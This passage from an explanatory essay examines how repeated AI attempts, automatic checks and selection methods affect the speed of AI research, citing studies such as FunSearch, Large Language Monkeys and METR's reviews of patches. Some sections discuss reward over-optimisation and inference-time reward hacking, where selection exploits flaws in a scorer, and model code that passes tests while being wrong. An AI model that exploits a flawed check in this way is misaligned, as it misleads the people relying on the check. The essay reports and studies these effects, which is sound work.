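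One obstacle is that AI does best at research with a single clear target. Agents can already adjust a training program repeatedly to lower a model's error on a test. But people don't always find a model with lower error more useful, and the best researchers make many improvements work together without undermining one another. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

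Lambert's other main concern is how many agents one person can direct. A researcher with three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but he thinks few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so extra agents repeat one another. He argues that the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take will ultimately determine how fast research moves. People will also still decide which projects get the most computing power.

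Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents show that companies can keep very large numbers of agents busy. This doesn't refute Lambert, because the count doesn't show how many people direct the agents or how valuable the last few thousand agents' work is. He is also arguing mainly about the pace of AI progress as a whole. He accepts that engineers have become far more productive, so he could be right about the pace even if researcher uplift turned out to be well above two.

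### How firm the limit is

A limit set by weak judgement lasts only until the judgement improves. In January 2025, in the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Ruthenis said he had seen roughly no improvement in AI's grasp of research direction and wider context from GPT-3 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another participant disagreed fairly strongly, and neither had a measurement. The models have since become far more capable, though in April 2026 Anthropic still said the speed-up was in execution rather than judgement.

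If judgement improves gradually, the share of work that AI can speed up will also rise gradually. Going from 50% to 80% raises the Amdahl limit from a twofold to a fivefold speedup. Greenblatt expects such a middle stage, with very fast engineers whose research decisions are passable. Ruthenis expected a jump, because he thought an AI that could reliably pick out the best ideas would be capable enough to replace human thinking altogether. Newman took a similar view, writing that a tenfold gain would require something near general human ability. If Ruthenis and Newman are right, fast AI with weak judgement gives a modest gain, and large gains come only from AI whose judgement is no longer weak.

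Newman initially argued that Amdahl's law would restrain progress even after AI reached the milestones in *AI 2027*, such as a "superhuman AI researcher". He withdrew this claim in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* because the forecasters had defined that system as one that beats people at every part of the job, which leaves no weak link. He instead questioned how long such a broad system would take to build, and whether AI would improve quickly at messy tasks with no clear right answer.

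Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Greenblatt argued that researchers could move to the lines of research that AI speeds up most. Newman called this a good point that "would have some impact", but still thought a tenfold gain would take very capable AI.

They disagreed more sharply about tasks at which AI is no better than a person. Newman imagined 200 activities in AI research, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, those ten take up at least 1% of the time, and progress can't become more than 100 times as fast. The counter-argument is that an AI with only human-level skill at those ten activities could still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit to 3,000. Newman accepted this for activities that benefit from speed and scale. But he replied that if AI is bad at choosing experiments, having many AIs choose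 them very quickly might not help much.

He then qualified his reply, writing that companies can usually trade some speed and scale for quality by having many copies agree on an answer, or by producing many candidates and keeping the best. The second method works only if they have a good way to tell which candidate is best.

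## The case that it depends on being able to check the work

The third position rests on Newman's point about producing many candidates and keeping the best. On this view, a weak system run many times is as useful as a strong one wherever someone can easily recognise right answers. Where that is difficult, the extra attempts mostly create more work to sort through.

Tasks differ greatly in how easy they are to check. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof, but once she has written it in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that tests every step) can confirm it quickly. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe many problems in the mathematical sciences as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". A research plan is hard both to write and to evaluate, since a laboratory may have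 to follow it for two years to find out whether it was any good.

### Generate-and-test

Generate-and-test is the simplest way to use many attempts. The user specifies a task and a check. The model writes several answers, choosing its words partly at random so that its attempts differ, and the user keeps the first answer that passes the check. If none pass, the user at least knows that the task is still unsolved.

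A perfect check, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, sets the upper limit on what extra attempts can achieve. Real checks sometimes accept wrong answers, which reduces the gain.

Let p be the single-attempt success rate on one problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

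1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage is the share of problems in a set that at least one of k attempts solves. It is calculated by averaging each problem's chance of being solved at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt has probability p of solving a problem, solving it takes 1/p attempts on average. The table applies the formula to five problems of very different difficulty.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
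|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage of the set | 12% | 35% | 55% | 73% |

Coverage can never exceed 80% here, because the fifth problem is a steady blind spot. Strictly speaking, a language model that gives every possible text some small probability will eventually solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts. But if its chance of success on each attempt is one in a trillion and an attempt costs a cent, the first right answer will cost about $10 billion on average. In practice, a blind spot is any problem where p is so small that getting a right answer would cost too much.

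### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The best-known experiment on repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). It tested models on five sets of problems: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), mathematics in a formal language that a proof checker can read (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). On most sets, the models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, each without any information about the others.

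On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per problem, it produced at least one solution that passed the tests for 56% of the problems. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The benchmark supplied the tests, but a programmer with a new bug may have to write them first.

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on the same problems, using the same surrounding software for each model.

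| Model | Attempts per problem | Cost per attempt | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 |

The weakest model solved the most problems for less than a third of the price. These totals include only the cost of the models, but making five attempts at each of the 300 problems instead of one also requires 1,200 more test runs. If each run cost more than about 2.4 cents, DeepSeek would no longer be cheaper than GPT-4o.

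Brown and colleagues gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the same amount of computing power. The small version had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but on CodeContests the large one almost always used computing power more efficiently. A likely reason is that when success is rare, k attempts give a coverage of roughly k × p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the large model uses nine times as much computing power per attempt, the small one is the better choice only if its success rate is more than a ninth of the large one's. On hard programming problems, it may well be lower than that.

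Repetition did not help every model. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But none of the eight Pythia models, an older family built for research, solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Ten thousand failures on a problem make a success rate above about 3 in 10,000 unlikely, though they don't prove that p is zero.

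On MATH, by contrast, the tiny Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%. Some of this may be luck, because an attempt counted as right if its final answer was right, and a model with 10,000 guesses can hit a small whole number by chance. To test for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 successful answers from a larger model on the easier word problems. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, but that is weak evidence about Pythia-160M.

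### Why the average improves so slowly

DeepSeek's model took 250 attempts at each bug to fix 56% of the set, because its chances varied so much from one bug to the next. With a 15.9% chance on every bug, it would have fixed 58% in five attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the failure rate falls with repeated attempts, using the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, with every further attempt multiplying it by 1 − p. The average over all the problems fell far more slowly, following a power law, in which the failure rate falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles.

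The two results fit together because easy problems soon stop contributing to the average. After a few hundred attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are on problems with a tiny p. Suppose a set contains every value of p between 0 and 1 in equal measure. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts and still 1% after 99. For a single problem with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it is only 0.2% after 9 attempts and practically zero after 99.

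More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The converse also holds under mild conditions. A small b means the set has many nearly impossible problems. Halving the failures takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, but about ten times as many if b is 0.3.

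Companies can also use this to plan. They can make a modest number of attempts, estimate how common the very hard problems are, and so predict what a much larger number of attempts would achieve. In tests on artificial data, this method needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the usual method's computing power.

Newer models start from a much higher level, but there are still problems they rarely solve. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bug reports, with one attempt, and 79.0% in at least one of eight attempts. If the model had had a 67% chance on every problem, eight attempts would have solved more than 99.9%, so it evidently had very little chance on about a fifth of them.

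METR's tests of AI agents show the same pattern. Each model attempted many of the tasks several times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted a task several times, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many of the failures therefore look more like consistent weaknesses than random mistakes.

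### What a check may cost

Suppose a weak model solves a task on 2% of attempts, at one cent per attempt, while a strong model solves it on 60% of attempts, at one dollar each. This hundredfold price gap is only slightly wider than the eightyfold gap per token between the cheapest and most expensive models of late 2026. The weak model needs 46 attempts to match the strong model's 60% chance of solving the task, since its chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.98^46, or just over 60%.

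Those 46 attempts cost 46 cents, and the strong model's single answer costs $1. The weak model is therefore cheaper only if each check costs less than about 1.2 cents. A short automatic test may well cost less than that. But if an engineer on $60 an hour needs five minutes to judge each answer, checking all 46 will cost $230. The strong model's answer will cost $6, including $5 for checking it.

A patient user can afford a slightly more expensive check. If one copy makes the attempts one after another and stops at the first success, it needs about 30 attempts on average. This avoids paying for unnecessary attempts, so the limit on the check's cost rises to about 2.3 cents. But it takes about 30 times as long as a single attempt, whereas 46 copies working at once take no longer than one.

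The example also assumes that every task has the same 2% chance. If half of the tasks have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 46 attempts cover only 42% of the tasks. No number of attempts would get past 50%, so the weak model could never match the strong one, however little each attempt costs.

Someone must also build the check. Suppose that takes $500 of an engineer's time, and each run then costs a tenth of a cent. The weak model saves a little over 49 cents per task, so the check pays for itself after about a thousand tasks. A company with thousands of similar tasks will save money this way, but one with a single unusual task would do better to buy the strong model's answer.

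### Checking long tasks in pieces

A model's single-attempt success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR summarises this with the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, not by how long the AI runs.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, where one mistake spoils the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering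 from mistakes.

A task of five half-lives succeeds with probability (1/2)^5, or once in 32 tries. Suppose someone can divide it into five pieces of one half-life each and check each piece before the agent starts the next. Each piece takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes ten short tries. If the half-life is an hour and failed attempts run to the end, the undivided task takes 32 tries of five hours each, or 160 hours of work, while the divided one takes 10 hours. The gap grows quickly with task length. A task of ten half-lives takes 1,024 full tries if undivided, but only 20 short ones if split into ten separately checked pieces.

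Ord presented the constant failure rate as a rough approximation and did not know whether it would hold for other kinds of task. A constant rate implies that an agent's time horizon at 80% success should be about a third of its horizon at 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The analysis used a more flexible formula, in which the success rate on a task of t half-lives is 2^(−t^κ). Ord's original model sets κ at 1, but the estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. At that value, a task of five half-lives succeeds 16% of the time. Dividing the task would then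 save about two thirds of the work, compared with more than nine tenths under the original model.

Zhao argues that such curves can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the agent has a 32% chance of success on half of the five-hour tasks and no chance on the others. The average is 16%, the same as with a κ of 0.6, but six tries will solve most tasks in the first group and none in the second. Ord mentioned this kind of problem in a 2025 footnote. Zhao used METR's repeated attempts to separate declining risk from differences between tasks, and found no evidence that the risk declines. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested that the risk rises, though only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. If the risk does rise, checking the work in pieces is even more valuable than Ord's first model implied.

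All of these figures depend on dividing the work into pieces that someone can check separately. A programmer can often test one part of a program before building the next. A research project is harder to divide, because a poor choice of experiment in the first month may look sound until the results arrive in the sixth.

### Feeding the scores back

Plain generate-and-test uses nothing from failed attempts. If a check gives a score, not just a pass or fail, the system can keep the best answer so far and have the model improve it. Suppose a solution needs ten separate improvements, and the model has a one in ten chance of making each. Starting from scratch each time, the model must make all ten in a single attempt, which takes ten billion tries on average. If the score reflects each improvement and the system builds on it, the average falls to about a hundred tries.

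FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is built on this idea. A person writes a program with one crucial function missing and an evaluator that scores whatever the completed program produces. FunSearch prompts a language model with two earlier versions of the function, usually high-scoring ones, to write a better one. It runs the new version, discards it if it doesn't work, and otherwise stores it with its score. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and replaces each with a new one, started from the best program of a surviving population.

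Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid so that no three lie on a line. The eight-dimensional grid has three positions in each direction, or 6,561 points in all. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before. A computer can check such a set almost instantly, because each of its 130,816 pairs of points lies on a line with exactly one other point, and the computer only has to confirm that this third point is not in the set.

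Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the set of 512, and the published results took roughly a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower one that gave better answers, and they found that the exact choice of model mattered little. This is strong evidence that many fast attempts can make up for lower quality when the check is fast and exact. The researchers added that FunSearch worked best when the evaluator was efficient, the score showed gradual progress, and a person could isolate the part to improve. They excluded theorem proving at the time because they saw no way to usefully score a partly finished proof.

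Google DeepMind's next system, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), changes whole program files and can work with evaluations that take hours. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and it does better with stronger models. So a better model can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, even with a good check. But AlphaEvolve also gives the model much more information about earlier attempts, which may explain part of the reduction. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find mathematical structures that improve known results on how hard certain optimisation problems are to solve even approximately.

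Later systems can be much simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) presents a single script that calls a model once per round and has no database of earlier programs. For $28, which presumably leaves out the researchers' time, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways of packing circles into a shape. Budgets vary enormously between systems. According to *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), one system makes about 150 model calls in a run, while another works through 204,800 candidates.

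It is less clear how much of the success comes from feeding scores back and how much from making many attempts. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) fairly compares the two approaches on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals from the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking afresh each time gained little after the first few proposals, while the versions that built on earlier programs kept improving. Such comparisons are rare in some fields. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommending and ranking items, which found that none had been compared by its developers with a random search on the same budget.

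These successes also depended on people who knew what to measure. The software company in the first example could have prevented its 300 copies' mistake by testing how long a search takes, but someone would first have had to read the complaints and see that speed was the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's users typically write its evaluator themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

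## How an imperfect check limits the gain

Most checks on ordinary work are imperfect. A test suite covers only some inputs, and a hurried reviewer overlooks things. A system that keeps trying until an answer passes gives such a check many chances to accept a wrong one.

Suppose right answers always pass, and each wrong answer passes with probability f, the rate of false acceptance. An attempt is right and passes with probability p, the single-attempt success rate. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it fails, and the system tries again. A failure doesn't affect the next attempt, so the first answer that passes is right with probability

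p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that an answer will pass the check, but not the chance that a passing answer is right.

In the earlier price comparison, the weak model had a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the strong model had a 60% chance. If both use a check that accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 99% of the strong model's accepted answers are right, compared with about 50% of the weak model's. With a perfect check, the weak model got a right answer on 60% of tasks in 46 attempts. With this check, the same number of attempts produces a right answer on 43% of tasks, a wrong answer that passes the check on 42%, and no accepted answer on the rest. After a thousand attempts, the weak model has an accepted answer for almost every task, but about half of those answers are wrong.

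The reason is easier to see in odds. An unchecked answer from the weak model has odds of 1 to 49 of being right. A check that removes 98% of wrong answers raises those odds fiftyfold, to 50 to 49. The strong model starts at 3 to 2, so the same check raises its odds to 75 to 1.

A second check that also accepts 2% of wrong answers improves the odds that an accepted answer is right by another factor of fifty, provided its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Together, the two checks accept 0.04% of wrong answers, and the weak model's accepted answers are right 98% of the time.

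| Wrong answers accepted (f) | p = 2% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 71% | 94% |
| 2% | 51% | 93% | 98.7% |
| 0.2% | 91% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.04% (two independent checks at 2%) | 98% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Independence between checks is hard to achieve. If one engineer misreads a request and writes two test suites for it, a program based on the same misreading may pass both. If half of the wrong answers that pass the first check also pass the second, only 67% of the weak model's accepted answers are right.

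The second check can take much more work per answer than the first, because few answers reach it. The weak model needs about 49 attempts on average before one passes both checks, and only about two of those reach the second check. With the first check in place, an engineer reads about two answers per task instead of 46.

### Programs that pass too few tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analysed this limit and measured it on short programming tasks. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model and checked them with the tests from HumanEval, a benchmark of small functions to write. To find incorrect programs that passed this check, they looked for ones that failed HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks.

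One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 became 2. The function passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. But the formula predicts much of the difference without this explanation, since weaker models write more wrong programs, and more of these pass even if the tests catch the same share. The difference came largely from tasks with poor tests.

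Some of the weaker models could never catch up with GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, by trying again, because their programs that passed the tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. The same pattern held on a second benchmark, MBPP. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways. For example, they were less likely to follow instructions about variable names or line length.

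Extra attempts can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A hidden bug may cost a company far more than it saved by having AI write the code. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and tried several penalties for a wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts were free. At higher penalties, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

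The first few attempts are the most trustworthy, because later ones go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model of two kinds of task. Based on data for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, they set the share of easy tasks at 58%, with an 87% chance of success per attempt. The other 42% were hard, with a 13% chance, and the tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. These values give the following results:

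| Attempt | Tasks that end here with a right program | Tasks that end here with a wrong program | Share of programs passing here that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, because the third does more harm than good on average. If the harm is twice the good, it should stop after one. If the harm is more than about five times the good, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. With unlimited attempts, the model would finish with right programs for 72% of the tasks and wrong ones for the other 28%.

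The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. As attempts increased, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so more attempts were worthwhile for them, especially when mistakes did little harm. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

The models are now old, and the tasks were short functions. Newer models solve such tasks far more often, so false acceptances are rarer, but people also give them much harder work. People also wrote the tests, but a company with a new task may have to let a model write them. Stroebl and colleagues left open how well that would work, though they expected that such tests might widen the gap between models and also reject some correct programs.

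### Recognising the good answer

A system can also choose an answer by comparing the candidates with one another instead of judging each one separately. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4 nano's eight attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. They measured how often a system could find a correct patch (a proposed change to the code) among the eight without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests.

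The system first prompts a model several times to judge whether each patch fixes the bug, and drops patches that get too few yes votes. GPT-5.4 nano then compares the remaining patches in pairs. Because models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, it compares each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the model picks it both times. The patch with the most wins is the final answer.

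This system solved 76.4% of the problems. A single attempt solved 67.0%, and a perfect choice among the eight patches would have solved 79.0%, so the system achieved 78.3% of the possible gain. However, the 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight patches per problem were right 68.4% of the time on average, and measured from that baseline, the system achieved about three quarters of the possible gain. In 89% of the problems the system got wrong, none of the eight patches was right, so better selection couldn't have helped. Doubling the attempts to 16 would have added little, because it raised the share of problems with at least one right patch only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

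This result is much better than Stroebl and colleagues' findings might suggest, but the two are compatible because GPT-5.4 nano, though cheap, isn't weak at these problems. Two thirds of its patches are right, so even a mediocre judge has a good chance of picking a correct one. The experiment doesn't show that selection would work as well for a model that succeeds 2% of the time. Selection also wasn't clearly cheaper than using a better model. Generating and judging eight patches cost about $1.25 per problem, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same 76.4% at a reported $1.05, although the two figures come from different set-ups.

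### How repetition strengthens a weak preference

A model that is only slightly better than chance at comparing two answers can still pick the right one reliably if it votes many times and its votes are independent. If each vote is right 55% of the time, the majority of 101 votes is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 votes about 99.9% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the errors increasingly cancel out, while the slight preference for the right answer remains.

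Sunkaraneni and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let each comparison favour the right answer with probability at least ½ + σ, so that σ is the model's edge over guessing. Let β be the smallest probability that one yes-or-no judgement rejects a wrong answer, and assume for simplicity that it never rejects a right one. With k candidates, m such judgements of each and r votes on each pair, the chance of choosing a wrong answer when a right one is available is at most

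k² × e^(−βm − 2rσ²)

The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge, so halving the edge quadruples the votes. Suppose a system uses only comparisons to choose among eight candidates and must be wrong at most 1% of the time. A small model had an edge of 0.40 on a set of mathematics problems, for which the formula gives 29 votes on each pair. Another model had an edge of 0.04 when comparing patches for SWE-bench Verified, for which it gives about 2,700. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer votes may be enough in practice.

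The guarantee assumes that the votes on a pair are independent and that the model is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair that contains a right and a wrong answer. A model might be right on 55% of comparisons because it always judges the same 55% of pairs correctly and always gets the rest wrong. A thousand votes on any one pair would then all agree, and the majority would still be right on only 55% of pairs.

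The experiment suggests that this was a large part of the problem. When the system used only comparisons, one vote on each pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2% and fifteen gave 75.9%. If every extra vote had added new evidence for the right patch, the result should have moved closer to 79.0%. The model probably repeated most of the remaining mistakes from one vote to the next.

Selection did worse elsewhere. For patches from Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, choosing by comparison gave 61.0%, while taking the shortest patch gave 62.8%. Taking the shortest patch isn't a good general rule, though, because it worked very badly for one of the other models. On CommonGen, where a model has to use every word on a list, selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The comparisons evidently favoured something other than including every word.

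Better information helped more than repetition. When the comparing model saw only the patches, which came from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, its edge was 0.04 and it achieved 24% of the possible gain. When it could also see the rest of the code, its edge on the same patches rose to 0.09 and it achieved 40% of the possible gain.

An exact check was better still where one existed. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about moving blocks, the first plan was right 59.5% of the time. Checking plans with a simple program raised this to 99.0%. The model-based judges did equally well but used more than six times as many tokens, including those for writing the plans.

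Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that a large supply of good candidates doesn't by itself make the bad ones recognisable. If 99 of a hundred identical-looking bottles are safe and one contains poison, picking up more bottles doesn't show which one to avoid. The chooser needs other evidence, such as a chemical test.

Even an exact check on the finished work may not help with choices along the way. A proof checker can confirm a complete proof, but it can't generally determine whether a promising first half can be completed. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that judging partial solutions can be extremely hard even when checking complete ones is easy. This limits the savings from checking a long task in pieces.

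### Choosing the highest score

Many systems use best-of-n, which means generating n answers, scoring each one and keeping the highest-scoring. The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If the score is flawed, generating more answers can make the chosen one worse, whereas with a pass-or-fail check, extra attempts stop improving the reliability of accepted answers.

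Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the score is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining one is worthless, but some flaw in the scorer gives it the highest score of all. The average quality of the chosen answer is then:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a worthless answer is among them | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
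| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 90 |
| 30 | 3% | 94 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 |

The first few dozen answers help because they include better ones. After that, there is little quality left to gain, and extra answers mainly add chances to find one that exploits the flaw in the check. The score of the chosen answer keeps rising, so someone who looks only at the score will think the answers are still improving.

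Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and used them to choose the best of n answers. As n grew, the large model's rating of the chosen answers first rose and then fell.

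They found a simple formula for the gain:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. The constant α describes the early benefit of selection, and β (different from the β above) describes the damage from the scorer's flaws. The gain is highest when d equals α/(2β) and falls after that. The researchers chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models with more training data gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

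Random error in the scores doesn't necessarily cause quality to fall. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the score adds an independent error with the same spread. The top-scoring answer out of 1,000 would then be 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 3.2 if the score were perfect. The error reduces the gain, but choosing from more answers still helps. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in their results needed another explanation, such as errors that become especially large among the highest scores.

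An AI company that tries a thousand ideas on small models and keeps the one with the best result is also using best-of-n. If some techniques help small models but fail on large ones, as Ruthenis argued, a wider search will find more of them. The company can guard against this by testing the best few ideas on larger models, as a second check that takes more compute.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a certain threshold. In their tests on school-level word problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. They designed a more cautious method that limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer the model rarely gives, and its accuracy didn't fall. But they also prove that when the score is inaccurate, no selection method can guarantee a nearly perfect choice, however much computing power it uses.

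*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an auction in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as n grows. The best n is therefore fairly easy to find, but only with reliable judgements of quality for a sample of answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the problem without removing it.

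The amount of human judgement behind a score also limits how much selection it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the amount of selection, equal to d² in the formula above. Once K exceeds log M, choosing from more answers no longer helps and may do harm. The logarithm makes progress slow. When training data is the limit, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for example 100 million instead of 100.

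Aouad and colleagues derived this formula from a simplified mathematical model and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results very well for scorers of several sizes. However, the judgements came from a large reward model, as in the 2022 study, so the experiment shows how well small models can imitate a larger one, but not how well either matches human judgement.

### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

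The selection experiment treated the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified as the truth, but they are only another check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares them with the opinions of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, and decided whether they would merge it (add it to the project).

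Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On the adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

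Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The newer Claude models in the study produced fewer serious faults than the older ones, and much of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of problems, and maintainers would accept half of those. By the maintainers' standard, 30% of its patches are good, and 30 of every 70 bad patches pass the tests. So f, the share of bad patches that pass, is about 43%. If a weak model produced a good patch 2% of the time and f were the same, only about 4.5% of its passing patches would be good, however many it wrote.

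METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and, unlike human programmers, could not respond to a reviewer. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks. The finding is still good evidence that code can pass these tests without being useful to a project.

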